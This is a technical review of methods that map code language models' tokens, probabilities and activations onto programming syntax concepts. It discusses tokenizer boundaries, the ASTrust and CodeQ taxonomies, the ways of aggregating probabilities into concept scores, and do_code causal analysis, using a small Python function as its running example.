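# Mapping the tokens and activations of code language models onto syntax concepts

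## What separates a model's tokens from the concepts programmers use?

A code language model is a neural network that writes and completes programs by predicting text one token at a time. A token is often a fragment of a word or a run of punctuation, and the network represents each one as a long list of numbers. Programmers describe the same code in terms of loops, conditions, parameters, and the scopes in which names are valid. Researchers in software engineering and machine learning have built several methods to translate between these two descriptions. They hope that someone who receives faulty code from a model could use these methods to find the weak spot, and perhaps its cause, in terms programmers already use.

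A short Python function makes the gap concrete. It comes from Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*, and it counts how often a character occurs in a string:

```python
def countCharts(string, character):
    count = 0
    for letter in string:
        if letter == character:
            count = count + 1
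    return count
```

Palacio and colleagues print a faulty version, in which the condition reads `if letter = charac:`. In Python, a single equals sign assigns a value and cannot be used in a condition, so any parser will reject the line. The name `charac` is a different kind of mistake. It is valid syntax but undefined, so the program would fail only when it reached that line.

### From text to tokens, probabilities and activations

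A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Most current models use byte-pair encoding or a close variant. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) explains that this procedure starts from single characters or bytes and learns from a large body of text which neighbours to merge into longer units. It chooses merges by how often the neighbours occur together, without using grammar. Before merging, the tokenizer usually splits the text in front of each space, so many tokens begin with a space and few end with one.

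Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*, a page in the company's course on language models, shows the result for a function whose first line, `def add_numbers(a, b):`, closely resembles that of `countCharts`. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits the function's name into ` add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers`. In the description on the next line, it keeps ` numbers` whole because its vocabulary has an entry for that word with a space in front. It splits the whole function into 36 tokens, while a tokenizer retrained on Python code produces 27. Six of the nine tokens saved come from merging each newline with the indentation after it.

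The model then works through the tokens from left to right. At each position it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = exp(y_wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the score of vocabulary token j, wᵢ is the token at position i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. In an invented example, suppose only three tokens could follow `for letter in`: ` string` with a score of 3, ` character` with 1 and ` count` with 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of ` string` is 20.1 / 23.8, or about 0.84. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

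For the parameter list of `countCharts`, Palacio and colleagues show the following token probabilities from GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion adjustable weights:

| Token | `(` | `str` | `ing` | `,` | `char` | `acter` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the probabilities of each name's two halves gives 0.16 for `string` and 0.01 for `character`. A programmer can't learn much from either number without first knowing that `char` and `acter` form one name, that the name is a parameter, and that a parameter can have any name the programmer chooses, which is one ordinary reason for a low probability.

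The model's layers sit between the incoming token and the outgoing scores. The model first looks up a fixed vector for the token, called its embedding. Each layer then updates this vector with information from the tokens that came before. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state. In `count = count + 1`, both occurrences of ` count` start from the same embedding, but their activations become different as the layers add information from what precedes each one. Researchers have to test whether that difference corresponds to anything a programmer would recognise, such as "written to" versus "read from".

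Layers differ in how they represent code, so a claim about a model's activations needs to specify the layer. Li and colleagues ran pairs of programs with the same meaning but different tokens through a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model and measured how similar the activations were at the end of each altered stretch. The similarity was almost zero at the first layer, rose through the middle layers for most of the alterations, and dropped again at the last layer, where the model has to produce particular output tokens. *Beyond Syntax How Do LLMs Understand Code* supports this pattern with evidence that early layers parse the syntax of a specific programming language and middle layers hold meaning that several languages share.

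### The same function as a tree

Compilers and code editors also begin by cutting the text up, but they follow the grammar of the language. This step, lexing, always divides `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces around the plus sign. A parser then assembles the pieces into a syntax tree. Tree-sitter, a parsing tool that Palacio and colleagues use, produces roughly this tree for `countCharts`:

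```
function_definition
├─ def
├─ identifier                  countCharts
├─ parameters
│  ├─ (
│  ├─ identifier               string
│  ├─ ,
│  ├─ identifier               character
│  └─ )
├─ :
└─ block
   ├─ assignment               count = 0
   ├─ for_statement
   │  ├─ for … in … :
   │  └─ block
   │     └─ if_statement
   │        ├─ if
   │        ├─ comparison_operator    letter == character
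   │        ├─ :
   │        └─ block           count = count + 1
   └─ return_statement         return count
```

The leaves of a syntax tree, such as `def`, `(` and each `identifier`, are terminal nodes, which cover actual text. All the nodes above them, such as `parameters`, `for_statement` and `if_statement`, are non-terminal. A grammar consists of a finite set of terminals and non-terminals, a start symbol, and production rules that define what each non-terminal may consist of. For example, one rule defines an `if_statement` as the keyword `if`, a condition, a colon and a block, in that order.

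The tree records structure that the raw text leaves implicit. `return count` belongs to the function's outer block, so it runs once, after the loop. Four more spaces in front of it would move it into the loop, and the function would stop after the first letter. The tree also keeps brackets and colons, which a strict abstract syntax tree leaves out. Papers on code models tend to call both kinds of tree an "AST", but the difference matters here because if a bracket has no node, its token has nothing to match.

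### Where the boundaries part

Fragments like `char` and `acter` are the easy case, since both lie inside a single `identifier` node. Palacio and colleagues build their definition on this pattern, so a terminal node may contain several tokens, but no token belongs to more than one terminal node.

Real tokenizers often break that rule. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2's tokenizer turns the closing `):` of the first line into one token, and `countCharts` has the same two characters in the same place. The bracket closes the `parameters` node, but the colon is a direct child of `function_definition`, so a single probability covers parts of two constructs. A tokenizer retrained on Python still has this problem. It splits `__init__(self` into ` __`, `init`, `__(` and `self`, so the last two characters of the method's name share a token with the bracket after it. Indentation is also difficult to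 map, because a token that holds only a newline and spaces covers no visible leaf, even though those spaces determine which block a line of Python belongs to.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how common such merging is. They took 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted how often the right-hand edge of a punctuation character falls inside a token. In Python, the share was between 64 and 68% for six of the seven tokenizers, including those of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and 25% for Gemma's. The count somewhat overstates the conflict with grammar because it includes cases like the middle of `==`, where no parser would cut. Even so, a method that matches tokens to nodes will encounter tokens like `):` in almost any file.

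These merged tokens also distort the model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a text and supplied the start of the repetition, cut off at a natural boundary that fell inside a token. Across Chinese, German and code, accuracy dropped by 60 to 95% compared with a cut at a token boundary, and larger models did no better. The cause is in the training data, where a colon almost never follows a lone `)` if the tokenizer always encodes `):` as one token. A prompt that ends with `def countCharts(string, character)` would therefore lower the probability of the colon, although the grammar requires one (or a return type and then a colon). That low probability would come from the tokenizer rather than from uncertainty about function definitions.

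Li and colleagues tested whether rewriting a program without changing its meaning affects a model's whole answer. They added optional spaces or changed the capitalisation style of names, then gave the original and rewritten versions to nine models for bug fixing, summarisation and translation between languages. Among the samples that a rewrite changed, answers switched from correct to incorrect or the reverse in 9.26% of cases for naming changes and 8.29% for spacing changes. Average accuracy moved far less because gains offset losses. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flip rate was 10.57% when naming changes altered how names split into fragments and 6.58% when they did not.

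It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the boundaries themselves, because the rewritten code is also rarer. On GitHub, Python programmers write `( )` with a space inside less than a thousandth as often as `()`. Some of the flips may reflect the unfamiliar style, and the comparison by fragments does not fully rule this out.

### Explaining one snippet or a whole model

Palacio and colleagues distinguish two uses for a mapping from tokens to syntax. A local explanation covers one piece of code. For `countCharts`, it might be the syntax tree with a number at every node, from which a programmer could see that the model gave the name `character` less probability than `string`. A global explanation summarises a model's behaviour over a dataset, for example that it gives higher probabilities to loops than to data types across thousands of snippets.

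Local and global figures cannot replace each other. A model with excellent average figures for conditions can still write `if letter = charac:`, and a single low probability in `countCharts` is not evidence of a general weakness. Someone repairing a function needs the local figures, while someone choosing between models or deciding what to add to the training data would use the global ones.

### Three things one can map

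Suppose a model completes `if letter ==` with `character`. To connect this completion to syntax, a researcher can start from the probability of the output, the input that influenced the output, or the activations in between.

Token probabilities are the most accessible, since many models expose them. Palacio and colleagues' method, ASTrust, combines them into a score for each syntax concept. The score shows whether the model gave a condition, for example, high or low probability. A low score means the condition is probably wrong only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Palacio and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and cite earlier work that found code models fairly well calibrated on completion. They also propose confidence as a proxy for the model's reasoning process, but a probability can't reveal that process, because two models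 can both arrive at 0.1 for quite different reasons.

Influence concerns which tokens in the prompt affect a prediction. The model may have written `character` because the name is in the parameter list, or because a comment above the function mentions a "given character". A method can remove or keep input tokens, check whether the prediction stays the same, and group the tokens that mattered by syntax concept. This shows which tokens are enough to preserve the prediction, but not what the network computes between input and output.

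Only activations give access to that middle part. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) groups them without labels. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the node type from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

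Token probabilities and probes provide evidence for different conclusions. A model could assign a probability of 0.99 to the token `for` using only good statistics about which words follow which, with no internal counterpart of "iteration". A probe that finds loops perfectly in the activations does not guarantee that the next loop the model writes will be correct. Palacio and colleagues also distinguish ASTrust from probing, because their method estimates whether predicted syntax is correct and does not assign meaning to internal representations.

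### The InterpretSE proposal

InterpretSE is the most explicit proposal for turning such mappings into a debugging aid. Daniel Rodriguez-Cardenas, a doctoral candidate at William & Mary and the second author of the ASTrust paper, presented it at a doctoral symposium in Trondheim in June 2025. InterpretSE would combine a taxonomy of syntax concepts with a method for clustering tokens, so that practitioners could examine and debug a model's output by concept. An accompanying benchmark would include test code, a metric and a protocol for applying the metric, all based on causal analysis.

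"Clustering" is an ambiguous word in this field. In ASTrust it means sorting tokens by a table fixed in advance. InterpretSE's focus on outputs suggests the same meaning, but Rodriguez-Cardenas does not define the term in the abstract. The abstract also reports no results, so its claim that practitioners will debug more effectively was still a prediction when it was written.

Work on the benchmark half began earlier. *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (2023), which Rodriguez-Cardenas co-wrote, introduced Galeras, a benchmark for studying code models through causal analysis. An earlier doctoral proposal, *Beyond Accuracy and Robustness Metrics for Large Language Models for Code*, called for shared test scenarios and several metrics in place of accuracy alone.

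*Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with BEHELM, a framework whose six dimensions of evaluation are interpretability, accuracy, efficiency, bias, fairness and robustness. BEHELM's taxonomy classifies test settings, such as the task and the programming language. The framework includes no list of syntax concepts and no test of InterpretSE, so ASTrust and its study with 27 participants are the closest this line of work has come to evidence that sorting tokens by concept helps anyone find a bug.

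## Who decides what counts as a syntax concept?

To sort tokens by concept, a researcher needs a taxonomy, which is a list of syntax concepts with rules for which tokens or tree nodes belong to each. A parser labels the nodes of `countCharts` with names such as `if_statement` and `identifier`, but researchers decide which names to combine and what to call each group. Their choices sometimes differ. In *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023), Palacio, Velasco and colleagues count brackets, parentheses and semicolons as "blocks" of code. A year later, much of the same group at William & Mary built ASTrust, which puts closing parentheses under "Scope".

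### Lists fixed in advance

The 2023 paper introduced do_code, a method for estimating whether a change to the code, such as fixing its bugs, causes a change in a model's performance. The paper groups its results into ten categories based on keywords for Java and eleven based on grammar for Python. A keyword list needs only a token's text, so it works even on fragments that no parser accepts, but it can't distinguish different uses of the same word. In Java, `default` marks both the fallback branch of a `switch` and an interface method that has a body. A grammar separates such uses by position. For example, Tree-sitter places a Python `if` in an `if_statement`, a `conditional_expression`, or the `if_clause` of a comprehension, which is a loop written inside brackets to build a list.

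ASTrust's ten categories rest on Tree-sitter's node names for Python. Palacio and colleagues assigned the nodes by hand, drawing on common definitions from object-oriented programming, and do not claim that the set is complete. These are some of the nodes they name:

| ASTrust category | Example nodes |
|---|---|
| Decisions | `if`, `elif`, `if_statement` |
| Iterations | `for_statement`, `while_statement` |
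| Exceptions | `try`, `raise` |
| Functional Programming | `lambda`, `list_comprehension`, `for_in_clause`, `if_clause` |
| Operators | `comparison_operator`, `boolean_operator` |
| Data Structures | `dictionary` |
| Data Types | `integer`, `float` |
| Testing | `assert_statement` |
| Scope | `)`, `]`, `return_statement` |
| Natural Language | `identifier`, `string`, `comment` |

The experiments group 32 kinds of node into the ten categories. Ten scores are easier to read than 32, but they hide differences within each category. For example, one CodeGen model scores 0.73 on Natural Language, which includes comments (0.49) and identifiers (0.89).

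Some category names also describe a purpose that the grammar does not record. Programmers write `assert` in ordinary code to catch impossible states, as well as in tests. Tests that use Python's standard `unittest` library mostly call methods such as `assertEqual`, whose names parse as identifiers. The Testing category therefore misses many real tests and includes some code that is not a test.

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2026) calls the corresponding category "asserts", a name that implies less. Its method, CodeQ, finds the prompt tokens that support a prediction and sorts them on three levels: concepts close to the individual token, such as `if`; categories, such as conditionals; and broad groups of categories. Of the 30 categories on the middle level, 19 describe code and 11 are parts of speech, such as noun, verb and preposition,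 from the language toolkit NLTK. Prompts often contain descriptions in English, and a syntax tree keeps a whole comment as one leaf, so node names alone cannot show that the noun "occurrences" mattered to a prediction and "the" did not.

The taxonomy's top level, which divides categories into "semantic" and "non-semantic", is harder to defend. It counts operators as non-semantic, although the bug in the faulty version of `countCharts` is an `=` written in place of `==`. Khati and colleagues derived the taxonomy by a process similar to open coding, in which researchers label examples and settle disagreements by discussion. They acknowledge that other categories are possible and that their choice could affect the results.

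For Java, where the task is to write tests, CodeQ also categorizes tokens by location, according to whether they come from a field, a constructor, a method signature or the method under test. Two `int` tokens can therefore belong to different categories.

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), an interactive tool that shows a model's confidence while the model writes, distinguishes units of code by size rather than subject. It defines five levels for Python: token, expression, statement, line and block. For ` character` in the condition of `countCharts`, these would be the token itself, the comparison `letter == character`, the `if` statement, the line of text and the surrounding block. A line is not a node in the syntax tree, but programmers read by line and error messages refer to line numbers.

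TokenScope also assigns each token that straddles two nodes to the node with the higher priority, and identifiers rank above delimiters. The token `__(` in `__init__(self` would count as part of the method's name, and its bracket would be left out of the totals. Like the other parser-based taxonomies, this one has trouble with broken code. Esmaeili and Fard warn that the analysis may fail on incomplete or invalid programs, which are often the ones people need to debug.

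### A list drawn from the model

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* presents CoCoA, a method that groups tokens whose activations lie close together before researchers name the groups, instead of starting with named concepts. The groups can reflect distinctions that a grammar lacks. For example, one group contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, which a parser treats only as identifiers but the researchers label as mathematical operations. Groups can also separate the uses of `<`, which compares two numbers, encloses a type in Java, or opens a block of PHP as part of `<?`.

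The names, however, come from people and GPT-4o, not from the model under study. Computer science undergraduates labelled 500 groups by hand, and the researchers then used GPT-4o to label groups at scale. When the prompt left out the surrounding code, GPT-4o gave the label "Opening Bracket" to a `<` that constrained a type. The improved prompt included example lines of code and specified the labels for round brackets. The researchers reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 semantic tags by filtering them manually and counting how often they occurred, but 21 groups still ended up under "Unclear Behavioral Role".

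People also influenced what could enter the list. The researchers removed the most frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these tend to form large, uninformative groups. CoCoA's tags therefore provide little information about how a model represents the characters that delimit blocks. Unlike a fixed list, a list like this can still reveal a distinction that nobody thought of beforehand. The advantage of a fixed list is that researchers can measure two models against the same categories.

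### Roles that variables play

A different kind of taxonomy comes from the psychology of programming. In 2002 Jorma Sajaniemi described recurring ways in which programs use variables, based on programs in textbooks. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, apply all eleven of these roles to the study of language models. A role depends on the values a variable takes over time and on where they come from:

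| Role | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | `limit = 4` |
| Stepper | Moves through values that are predictable from the start | `i += 1` |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `node = node.next` |
| Follower | Takes on the previous value of another variable | `prev = node`, just before `node` moves on |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value met | `line = file.readline()`, in a loop |
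| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | `best = max(best, price)` |
| Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of many values | `total += price` |
| One-way flag | Has two possible values and changes at most once | `found = True` |
| Container | Holds elements that the program adds or removes | `queue.append(job)` |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements once it has them | `names.sort()` |
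| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | `tmp`, while two values swap places |

Syntax alone can't determine these roles. `i += stride` and `total += price` have the same syntax tree, but `i` is a stepper if `stride` stays constant, and `total` is a gatherer if `price` changes with the input. Vasson and colleagues therefore use code property graphs, which add the order of execution and the flow of data to the tree. They wrote a rule for each role, and AI coding agents turned the rules into programs. For example, a variable normally counts as a most-wanted holder only if the program compares it with a candidate value to decide whether the candidate replaces it.

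In `countCharts`, the parameters `string` and `character` are fixed values and `letter` is a walker. The role of `count` is less clear. It runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on like a stepper, but its final value depends on the letters in the string, like a gatherer's. It seems to fit neither role under the published rules. A stepper's updates, and any condition that controls them, may depend only on fixed values and other steppers, but the condition here involves `letter`. A gatherer has to add something that varies, but each update to `count` adds 1.

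In a check against human labels for 660 variables, the automatic rules found all 19 variables that people had labelled most-wanted holders, 22 of the 38 steppers, and only 14 of the 30 most-recent holders. The details of the rules therefore affect which variables get studied. For example, a study of steppers that uses the automatic labels covers only those that fit a strict rule.

The roles do have better evidence as a description of how programmers think. When Sajaniemi and Raquel Navarro Prieto asked professional programmers to sort cards, the groupings were consistent with the roles, although people varied in how they interpreted the behaviour. The user studies of ASTrust and CodeQ asked people to rate explanations that used a finished list, which is a weaker test of the list itself. Roles also work across languages because their definitions don't refer to grammar. Vasson and colleagues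 applied them to a collection of 3.5 million variables from code in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. However, roles describe only variables, and about half of the variables in that collection received no role.

### Control flow

A parser captures control flow better than any other concept that programmers use. An `if_statement` node has a condition, a body and sometimes an `else` branch, so a taxonomy can take the concept "decision" almost directly from the syntax tree.

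Even so, the tree records how someone wrote a loop, and the same loop can take other forms. Either of these lines could replace the body of `countCharts`:

```python
return sum(letter == character for letter in string)
return string.count(character)
```

The first still visits each letter, but its loop is a `for_in_clause`, which ASTrust classifies as Functional Programming. The second has no loop in its tree because the repetition happens inside Python's built-in `count` method. A model that writes the second version gets no Iterations score for this function, no matter how well it handles repetition.

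A syntax tree also does not explicitly show the order of execution. A program analyser derives it by building a control-flow graph, which links each statement to those that can run next. The graph shows, for example, that a `return` inside a loop ends the loop early.

### Types

If the first line of the function were `def countCharts(string: str, character: str) -> int:`, the parser would return three `type` nodes. Without these annotations, it returns only the names.

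The type of `count` is fairly easy to infer, because the function starts it at the integer 0 and adds 1, but nothing in the function fixes the type of `string`. Despite its name, `string` could be a list of words, and the function would then count how often one word occurs. A type checker would have to look at every call to the function to find out what it receives, and these calls may be in other files.

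This is a problem for one of the explanations that Palacio and colleagues use to introduce ASTrust, in which a developer learns that the predicted type of the `character` parameter may be wrong because the model's confidence is low. In the `countCharts` code they print, `character` has no type, so there is no type prediction to score, and a low probability there applies to the choice of name.

The Data Types category is also confusing. In Tree-sitter's Python grammar, `integer` and `float` nodes are literal numbers, such as the `0` and `1` in `countCharts`. The word `float` in an annotation is an `identifier` inside a `type` node, yet the paper uses that word as an example of the category. The type of a literal string is as clear as that of a literal number, but ASTrust puts literal strings under Natural Language. That category suits an error message in English, but strings in code are often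 file paths, search patterns or dictionary keys.

Types are easier to identify in Java, because a declaration such as `int count = 0;` normally names the type, and the parser gives that word its own node. A "types" category would therefore cover almost every declaration in Java, but optional annotations and perhaps some numbers in Python.

### Scope

The scope of a name is the part of a program in which it refers to a particular declaration. A syntax tree contains the functions and blocks that matter for scope, and it contains the names, but it does not link a name to its declaration. Making that link, called name resolution, takes the rules of the language:

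```python
count = 0

def add():
    count = count + 1
```

A call to `add` fails. Because the function assigns to `count`, Python treats `count` as a local variable throughout the function, which has no value when the addition starts. Adding the line `global count` at the top of the function would make every `count` refer to the same variable, and the code would work. In both versions, the parser labels each `count` as an `identifier`.

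Blocks don't reliably show a variable's scope either. In Java, a variable that a `for` loop declares is valid only inside the loop. In Python, functions and classes create new scopes but ordinary loops do not, so `countCharts` could still use `letter` after its loop ended.

The nodes that Palacio and colleagues list under Scope are `)`, `]` and `return_statement`. This has some logic, since a `return` ends the function call in which local names are valid, and in Java a closing brace ends the scope of the variables declared in its block. But Python marks its blocks by indentation, and its `)` and `]` mostly close calls, lists and indexes. The best Scope score in the study, 0.94, is therefore largely a score for closing brackets and completing `return` statements. This could be useful, since a missing bracket stops a program from running, and the model has to predict when to close one where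 a comma or an operator could often come next instead. Yet the score would not reveal the most ordinary scope error, a name that refers to nothing.

The undefined `charac` in the faulty `countCharts` is such an error, but ASTrust counts it under Natural Language because it is an `identifier`. That category is large, since 11 of the 28 leaves in the correct function's tree are identifiers, and it mixes two different situations. Any name would do in the parameter list, so a low probability for `character` there is no cause for concern. When the condition uses the name again, only a name already in scope will work, so a low probability there may point to a mistake. An accurate Scope score would have to resolve the names first and then report new, repeated and undeclared names separately.

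## How are token probabilities combined into a score for each syntax concept?

ASTrust turns the probabilities of individual tokens into one score per concept in four steps. It obtains a probability for every token in a piece of code, matches the tokens to the leaves of the syntax tree, combines the probabilities upwards through the tree, and groups the node scores by category. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version, ASTxplainer, and explains some of these steps more fully.

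### Matching tokens to leaves

At each position, ASTrust keeps only the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next in the text. After `if letter` in `countCharts`, it would record the probability of ` ==`, even if the model gave ` in` a higher probability.

ASTxplainer matches tokens to nodes by position. Tree-sitter records where each node starts and ends in the text, and the method collects all tokens within that range. For example, all seven tokens from `(` to `)` lie within `parameters`. Matching ignores any space the tokenizer has attached to a word.

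Merged tokens such as `):` don't fit Palacio and colleagues' assumption for ASTrust that each token belongs to a single leaf. Taken literally, the position rule would count `):` towards `function_definition` but not towards the bracket or the colon, because the token extends beyond each of them. The paper's worked example shows `)` as a separate token, but the example is probably simplified, because its model, GPT-Neo, uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which normally merges the two characters. Losing these tokens would affect the Scope category most, since closing brackets make up much of it.

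TokenScope's priority rules avoid this loss. Esmaeili and Fard count a node as a candidate for a token if the token lies entirely inside the node or overlaps its start or end, so every overlapping token gets a node. However, that node receives the token's whole probability. If a model gives a high probability to a method's name ending in `__` but is uncertain whether a bracket follows, a low probability for `__(` will look like uncertainty about the name.

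### Mean, median or minimum

Aggregation then combines the probabilities inside a node into one score. Palacio and colleagues allow the mean, the median or the maximum, and both of their papers define the score as the median. Both illustrate aggregation with the parameter list of `countCharts`, whose five leaves have the values 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The ASTrust paper gives the `parameters` node a score of 0.234, which is the mean of these values rather than their median, 0.1.

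Other work on model confidence uses further rules. *Functional Entropy* (2026) scores a whole answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities or by the lowest one. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) adds the mean of the K lowest probabilities, on the hypothesis that a few local decisions determine whether an edit is correct. Applied to the same parameter list, these rules give very different scores:

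| Rule | Score for `(string, character)` |
|---|---|
| Highest token | 0.5 |
| Mean of the seven tokens | 0.239 |
| Mean of the five leaves | 0.234 |
| Geometric mean of the seven tokens | 0.18 |
| Median | 0.1 |
| Mean of the three lowest tokens | 0.09 |
| Lowest token | 0.07 |
| Product of the seven tokens | 0.0000056 |

Only the product of the token probabilities is the probability of a particular event, namely that the model writes exactly this parameter list. But the product shrinks with every extra token, so it makes long constructs look worse than short ones.

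The same problem arises within a single name. *FLARE* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of a name's fragments, as in the earlier figures of 0.16 for `string` and 0.01 for `character`. A name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces may then score lower than one it keeps whole. *FLARE* therefore compares the product with two corrected versions, one that averages the logarithms of the probabilities and one that adds a fixed bonus for each extra token. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.4 for `string` and 0.1 for `character`, the same values that ASTrust reports.

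When looking for a bug, the rule for combining token probabilities can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of `if letter = character:` the invented probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95. The median (0.9) and the mean (0.71) both exceed 0.6, the threshold that Palacio and colleagues use for an acceptable score, although the third token, `=`, is almost certainly wrong. The minimum (0.01) would reveal the problem but would also flag many correct lines that contain an unusual name.

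Aggregating probabilities up the tree also mixes the scores of different concepts. The `for_statement` node in `countCharts` covers the whole loop, including the `if` statement and `count = count + 1`. The probability of `==` therefore contributes to the scores for the comparison, the `if` statement, the loop and the function. A low score for a loop may come from any line in its body, so a programmer would need to follow the scores down the tree to find the cause.

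### From one snippet to a whole model

For a local explanation, ASTrust displays a score at each node of the tree. A global explanation uses scores from many snippets. Palacio and colleagues summarised the scores for each of their 32 kinds of node with a bootstrapped median, repeatedly drawing random samples from the scores and taking medians. They then combined the results by category. A snippet with no loops has no value for Iterations, so it does not lower the score.

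They applied this to 12 open models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. All the models had learned from code published up to 2021, and the test code came from changes to Python projects on GitHub during 2022, so the models could not have memorised it. The models are tiny by current standards, and the results are mainly of historical interest. These are the scores for five of them:

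| Category | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 2.7B | CodeGen 2B, mostly English | CodeGen 2B, several programming languages | CodeGen 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Data Structures | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
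| Functional Programming | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Operators | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Data Types | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Natural Language | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The score for Data Types rises from 0.33 with the weakest model to 0.83 with the best, while the score for Iterations rises only from 0.74 to 0.81. An overall average would hide this difference, which is the best reason to report scores by concept.

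Much of the improvement comes from the training data. The three CodeGen models have the same size and design, and each later one continued training from the one before. Their Data Types scores rise from 0.50 to 0.71 and then 0.83. CodeParrot, which has only 110 million parameters but was trained on Python, gets 0.47 on that score, the same as the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

The reasons for the individual scores are less certain. The ASTxplainer paper suggests that Iterations starts high because `for` and `while` are also English words with similar meanings. That could explain high probabilities for the keywords, but a `for_statement` also includes the rest of the loop. The paper attributes the low Data Types scores to a lack of context, because types often appear near the start of a snippet. A simpler explanation may be that the category is mostly literal numbers, and the text before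 a number often leaves several values possible.

The 2024 paper also doesn't replicate the 2023 results, because all 120 category scores are identical in the two papers. Their descriptions of the test data differ: the 2023 paper describes about 50,000 snippets from projects with more than 100 stars, and the 2024 paper describes code from the 200 most popular projects. Each model's overall figure is also the same, though the 2023 paper calls it the global syntax score and the 2024 paper calls it "intrinsic performance". For the best model, this figure is 0.84, which is the average of its ten category scores. Agreement between the category scores and "intrinsic performance" is therefore weak support for the method.

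### Predicting someone else's code

Palacio and colleagues gave every model the same human-written code and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token. Using the same code makes the comparison fair, but it limits what the scores can show, because the models did not write the code themselves.

If a test file contains the loop version of `countCharts`, a model that would have written `return string.count(character)` gives a low probability to `count = 0`, the start of the human's solution, even though the model's own solution is shorter and correct. The model then receives the human's tokens regardless of what it would have generated. For example, it is given `for letter in` and only has to predict `string`. The test therefore doesn't show how the model continues after its own early mistakes, which become part of its input when it writes code by itself.

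A high Iterations score therefore means that a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in these projects' loops. It doesn't measure how often the model would write loops correctly. Palacio and colleagues also calculated CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a model's code resembles a human reference. Neither measure involves running the code. CodeBLEU ranked the models differently, with the small Python CodeParrot at 0.194 and the best CodeGen model at 0.181, although their overall probability scores were 0.61 and 0.84. Palacio and colleagues take this as a sign that ASTrust provides information that CodeBLEU doesn't. The difference also shows that assigning high probabilities to human code and writing similar code are separate abilities.

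When ASTrust explains code that a model has generated, the probabilities are those the model assigned to the tokens it chose. They could then indicate errors if the model is well calibrated. The 0.6 threshold has no special meaning in either setting, and Palacio and colleagues describe it as adjustable.

### Correlation and cause in do_code

Palacio and colleagues wanted to show that the category scores help explain a model's overall performance. They used a procedure from do_code, their earlier method for causal analysis, to address confounders, which are variables that affect both the suspected cause and the outcome. Confounders are a common problem in comparisons between models and datasets. For example, if a model does worse on buggy code, the bugs may be the cause, but buggy functions may also be longer, and length may make them harder to predict.

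For do_code, Palacio and colleagues divide the analysis into four steps. A researcher first draws a graph of the assumed causes: the treatment T (for example, buggy or fixed code), the outcome Y (the model's performance) and the confounders Z. The graph then determines which formula removes the influence of the confounders. In the simplest case, it is the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

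The expression do(T = t) means setting the treatment to t, as in an experiment. The formula compares buggy and fixed functions of the same length, then averages the results, weighting each length by how common it is in the whole dataset. An ordinary correlation instead weights each length by how common it is within the buggy functions and within the fixed ones.

In the third step, the researcher estimates the effect from data. When the treatment is a number, do_code uses linear regression, and the effect is the slope after accounting for the confounders. In the fourth step, the researcher tries to refute the estimate. Replacing the treatment with random values (a placebo) should bring the estimate close to zero. Adding a random extra confounder or removing a random part of the data should leave the estimate almost unchanged.

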